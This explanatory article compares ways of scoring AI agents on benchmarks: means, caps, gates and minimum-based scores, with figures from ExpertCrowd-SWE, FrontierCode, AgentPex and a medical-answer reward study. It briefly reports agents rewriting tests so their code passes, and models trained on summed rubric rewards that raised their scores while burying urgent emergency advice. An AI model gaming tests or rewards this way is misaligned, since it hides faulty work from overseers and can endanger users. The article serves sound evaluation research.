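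This reply supports stronger tests more than it supports process scores. A good test suite would fail the partial fixes and pass the unusual but valid solutions, while a process score marks down both. AgentLens identified the partial fixes automatically, from signals such as low coverage of the known solutions, so someone would have to examine the patches to confirm that they are incomplete.

Process scores are more useful when the steps an agent takes have consequences beyond the final result. An agent that retries until something works can do damage when its actions are irreversible. Developers who train new models on every passing run also risk teaching them to retry blindly.

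The scores may also help to distinguish failures that look the same in test results. Of the 679 failing runs, 54.9% scored at least 40, a level that Sahoo and colleagues interpret as a reasonable strategy with a localised error. Nobody repaired those errors to see whether the patches would then pass, so which failures were near misses is still a guess.

### Four ways to combine the same marks

Once a grader has separate marks for strategy, working model and execution, it usually has to turn them into one number. Suppose the bakery's agent gets 0.9 for its strategy, 0.1 for a working model with the wrong range, and 0.9 for its execution. The mean is 0.63. The *geometric mean*, which multiplies the marks and takes the cube root, is

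$$\sqrt[3]{0.9\times0.1\times0.9}\approx0.43,$$

and the minimum is 0.1. A *cap* sets the highest score that work can get if it fails an essential criterion. The table compares this agent with a mediocre one that gets 0.55 for everything.

| Rule | Bakery's agent | Mediocre agent | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.55 | Bakery's agent |
| Mean with a cap at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Bakery's agent |
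| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.55 | Mediocre agent |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.55 | Mediocre agent |

So changing how marks are combined can reverse a ranking even when the marks stay the same, which is consistent with the first section's hypothesis about arithmetic. The mean lets good marks make up for bad ones the most, and in this example two good marks hide an error that strands a van. PaperBench's weighted tree also lets good marks make up for bad ones.

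The cap lowers the score by only 0.03. It would lower the score of nearly perfect work more. For example, marks of 1, 0.1 and 1 average 0.70, which the cap would reduce to 0.60. It would not change an average already below 0.60. A cap at this level keeps fatally flawed work from getting top marks, but such work can still score higher than work that is mediocre throughout.

With the minimum, high marks can't make up for a low one, but most of the information is lost. An agent with marks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would tie with the bakery's agent, although the bakery's agent needs only one number corrected and the other needs to start again. The geometric mean distinguishes them, at 0.10 and 0.43, but it depends heavily on exactly how low the lowest mark is. If a judge gave the bakery agent's working model 0.2 instead of 0.1, the mean would rise by 0.03 and the geometric mean by 0.11.

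### Caps, gates and the lowest critical score

*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark from November 2026, uses a cap for some failures and a zero for others. Engineers wrote 100 tasks for it, typically with about ten weighted criteria each. If $c_i$ is the mark for criterion *i*, $w_i$ its weight and $\kappa$ the task's cap, a run scores

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any gate fails,}\\ \min\left(\sum_i w_ic_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if the gates pass but a blocker fails,}\\ \sum_i w_ic_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

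In software tasks, a blocker is an essential property of the code change, and failing one caps the score at, for example, 0.60. A *gate* is a condition that a maintainer would insist on whatever the change's other merits, such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched. An agent that rewrites a test to make its own code pass scores zero.

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Of the 3,495 scored runs, 274 (7.8%) had their scores capped by a failed blocker and 80 (2.3%) had theirs reduced to zero by a failed gate. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% would rise by 3.7 points and GPT-6 Astra's 63.7% by 2.9. The paper states that the ranking would stay the same, but according to its figures, the order near the bottom would change. Grok 4.6, which is last with 32.2%, would rise to 35.1% and overtake both Qwen 3.8 Max (34.7%) and DeepSeek V4.1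 Flash (33.6%). The differences between these three are too small to be statistically meaningful, so on this benchmark the rules affect individual runs much more than the overall order.

FrontierCode has no caps, so a patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and some blockers concern style. One task asks the agent to send every warning in a program through a new function called LOG_WARNING. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same output, but if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, the lines of a warning will end up in different places. Lu and colleagues count this as a blocker, so the patch scores zero, whereas under a cap at 0.60 it could have scored up to 0.60. The plan was sound and the correction is trivial, so the zero shows only that the maintainer wouldn't merge the patch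 yet.

A third design ties the limit to the lowest mark. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a tool in which LLM judges check customer-service traces against rules taken from the agent's instructions. Its final score is

$$S=\min\left(\min_{c\in C}S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_iS_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right),$$

where *C* is the set of critical checks. The total is a weighted average that can't exceed the lowest critical score. If the working model were critical, the bakery's agent would get 0.1, while a low mark on a minor check would only pull down the average.

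The score then depends heavily on which checks count as critical. In one τ²-bench run, an agent cancelled two duplicate flight bookings and left the database in the correct state. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, the score of its critical check on output, because of four small lapses of style, such as remarking that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense". The agent also never confirmed that the cancellations had gone through, which seems more serious. Yet the check on following the plan is also critical, so that check must have given the run at least 85.

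Sharma and colleagues warn that AgentPex can penalize one mistake twice, because an LLM derives its rules from the instructions and the same instruction can appear under two headings. This affects the minimum less than the average, since two low marks for one mistake limit the total no more than the lower one would alone.

### Training on a sum

When a combined score is used as a training reward, as it was for the replication agent Faraday, the rule for combining its parts also affects what the model learns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested this with small models that answer medical questions. An LLM judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results.

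Treating the marks of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 as probabilities shows the incentive. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of clearly telling the patient to seek emergency care, and a 90% chance of meeting each of two easy criteria, such as advising rest. With equal weights, raising any of these chances by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward, so training favours whichever is easiest to improve. If the reward is given only when all three criteria are met, and the criteria are independent, the same increase adds 0.081 for the emergency advice and 0.009 for an easy criterion.

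The study measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. It also measured *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
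| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, all-or-nothing | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters. Length alone doesn't explain the fall, because appropriateness was 27.1 even after the model was trained to write answers 42% shorter.

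Changing only how the criteria are combined recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 lost points. This is evidence of compensation, but most of the loss remained. In science questions, where training on the sum lost 11.2 points, changing the combination alone recovered at most 3.2, while also rewriting the criteria recovered 7.5. The content of the criteria therefore matters at least as much there as how the reward combines them.

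The last two rows also weaken the case for strict gates. Partial credit within a group worked about as well as all-or-nothing marking, so the improvement seems to come from judging related criteria together rather than from marking strictly. The groups' scores are still added together, so a high score in one group can make up for some of a low score in another, and the trained model still wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained one. An LLM scored appropriateness, and the study did not train a coding agent. A coding agent rewarded separately for documentation, formatting and correct behaviour would face the same kind of incentive, though it would have fewer ways to make incorrect code look correct when a program can test that code.

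### The cost of a wrongly judged gate

A must-pass rule turns a grader's small error into a large one. If a patch is sound and each of *k* gates wrongly fails it with probability $\varepsilon$, independently, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

If each of ten gates independently has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a sound patch, about 18% of sound patches will fail at least one gate. Sound patches would then lose an average of 18 points out of 100 if a failed gate sets the score to zero, or about 7 if it caps the score at 60. If the ten conditions were ordinary criteria with equal weights, the average loss would be 2 points.

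Some graders err far more often than that. When given the company's policy, GPT-5.6 Sol marked most of the correct customer-service runs as failures. Even experts are inconsistent about merging. In METR's follow-up, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR attributes part of this to subjective judgement about the last details, since the reviewers rated these patches, on average, about 90% of the way to mergeable. If a must-pass criterion had relied on one maintainer's verdict, nearly a third of the patches would have scored zero.

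Must-pass criteria are safer when a program can check them, such as whether the agent edited a test file, and when someone has tried them on good work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, deterministic checks fully grade 90 of the 100 tasks, and 35 tasks include alternative valid solutions that the grader must accept. FrontierCode also tests whether its criteria reject a different correct solution, written for this check.

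One task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows how much a score can depend on a single must-pass criterion, or gate. The task concerns what happens when a user cancels a job in Asynq, a system for running background tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model overall, scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ranked sixth, averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues call this the clearest case of a gate catching what tests alone would reward. An average would have hidden a serious fault in Opus's work if the gate is right, but if the gate is wrong, the five zeros are not evidence of how good that work was.

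Human merge decisions are also an imperfect reference for checking must-pass criteria. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged, often because reviewers found cases that the merged code handled badly. In one task, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.
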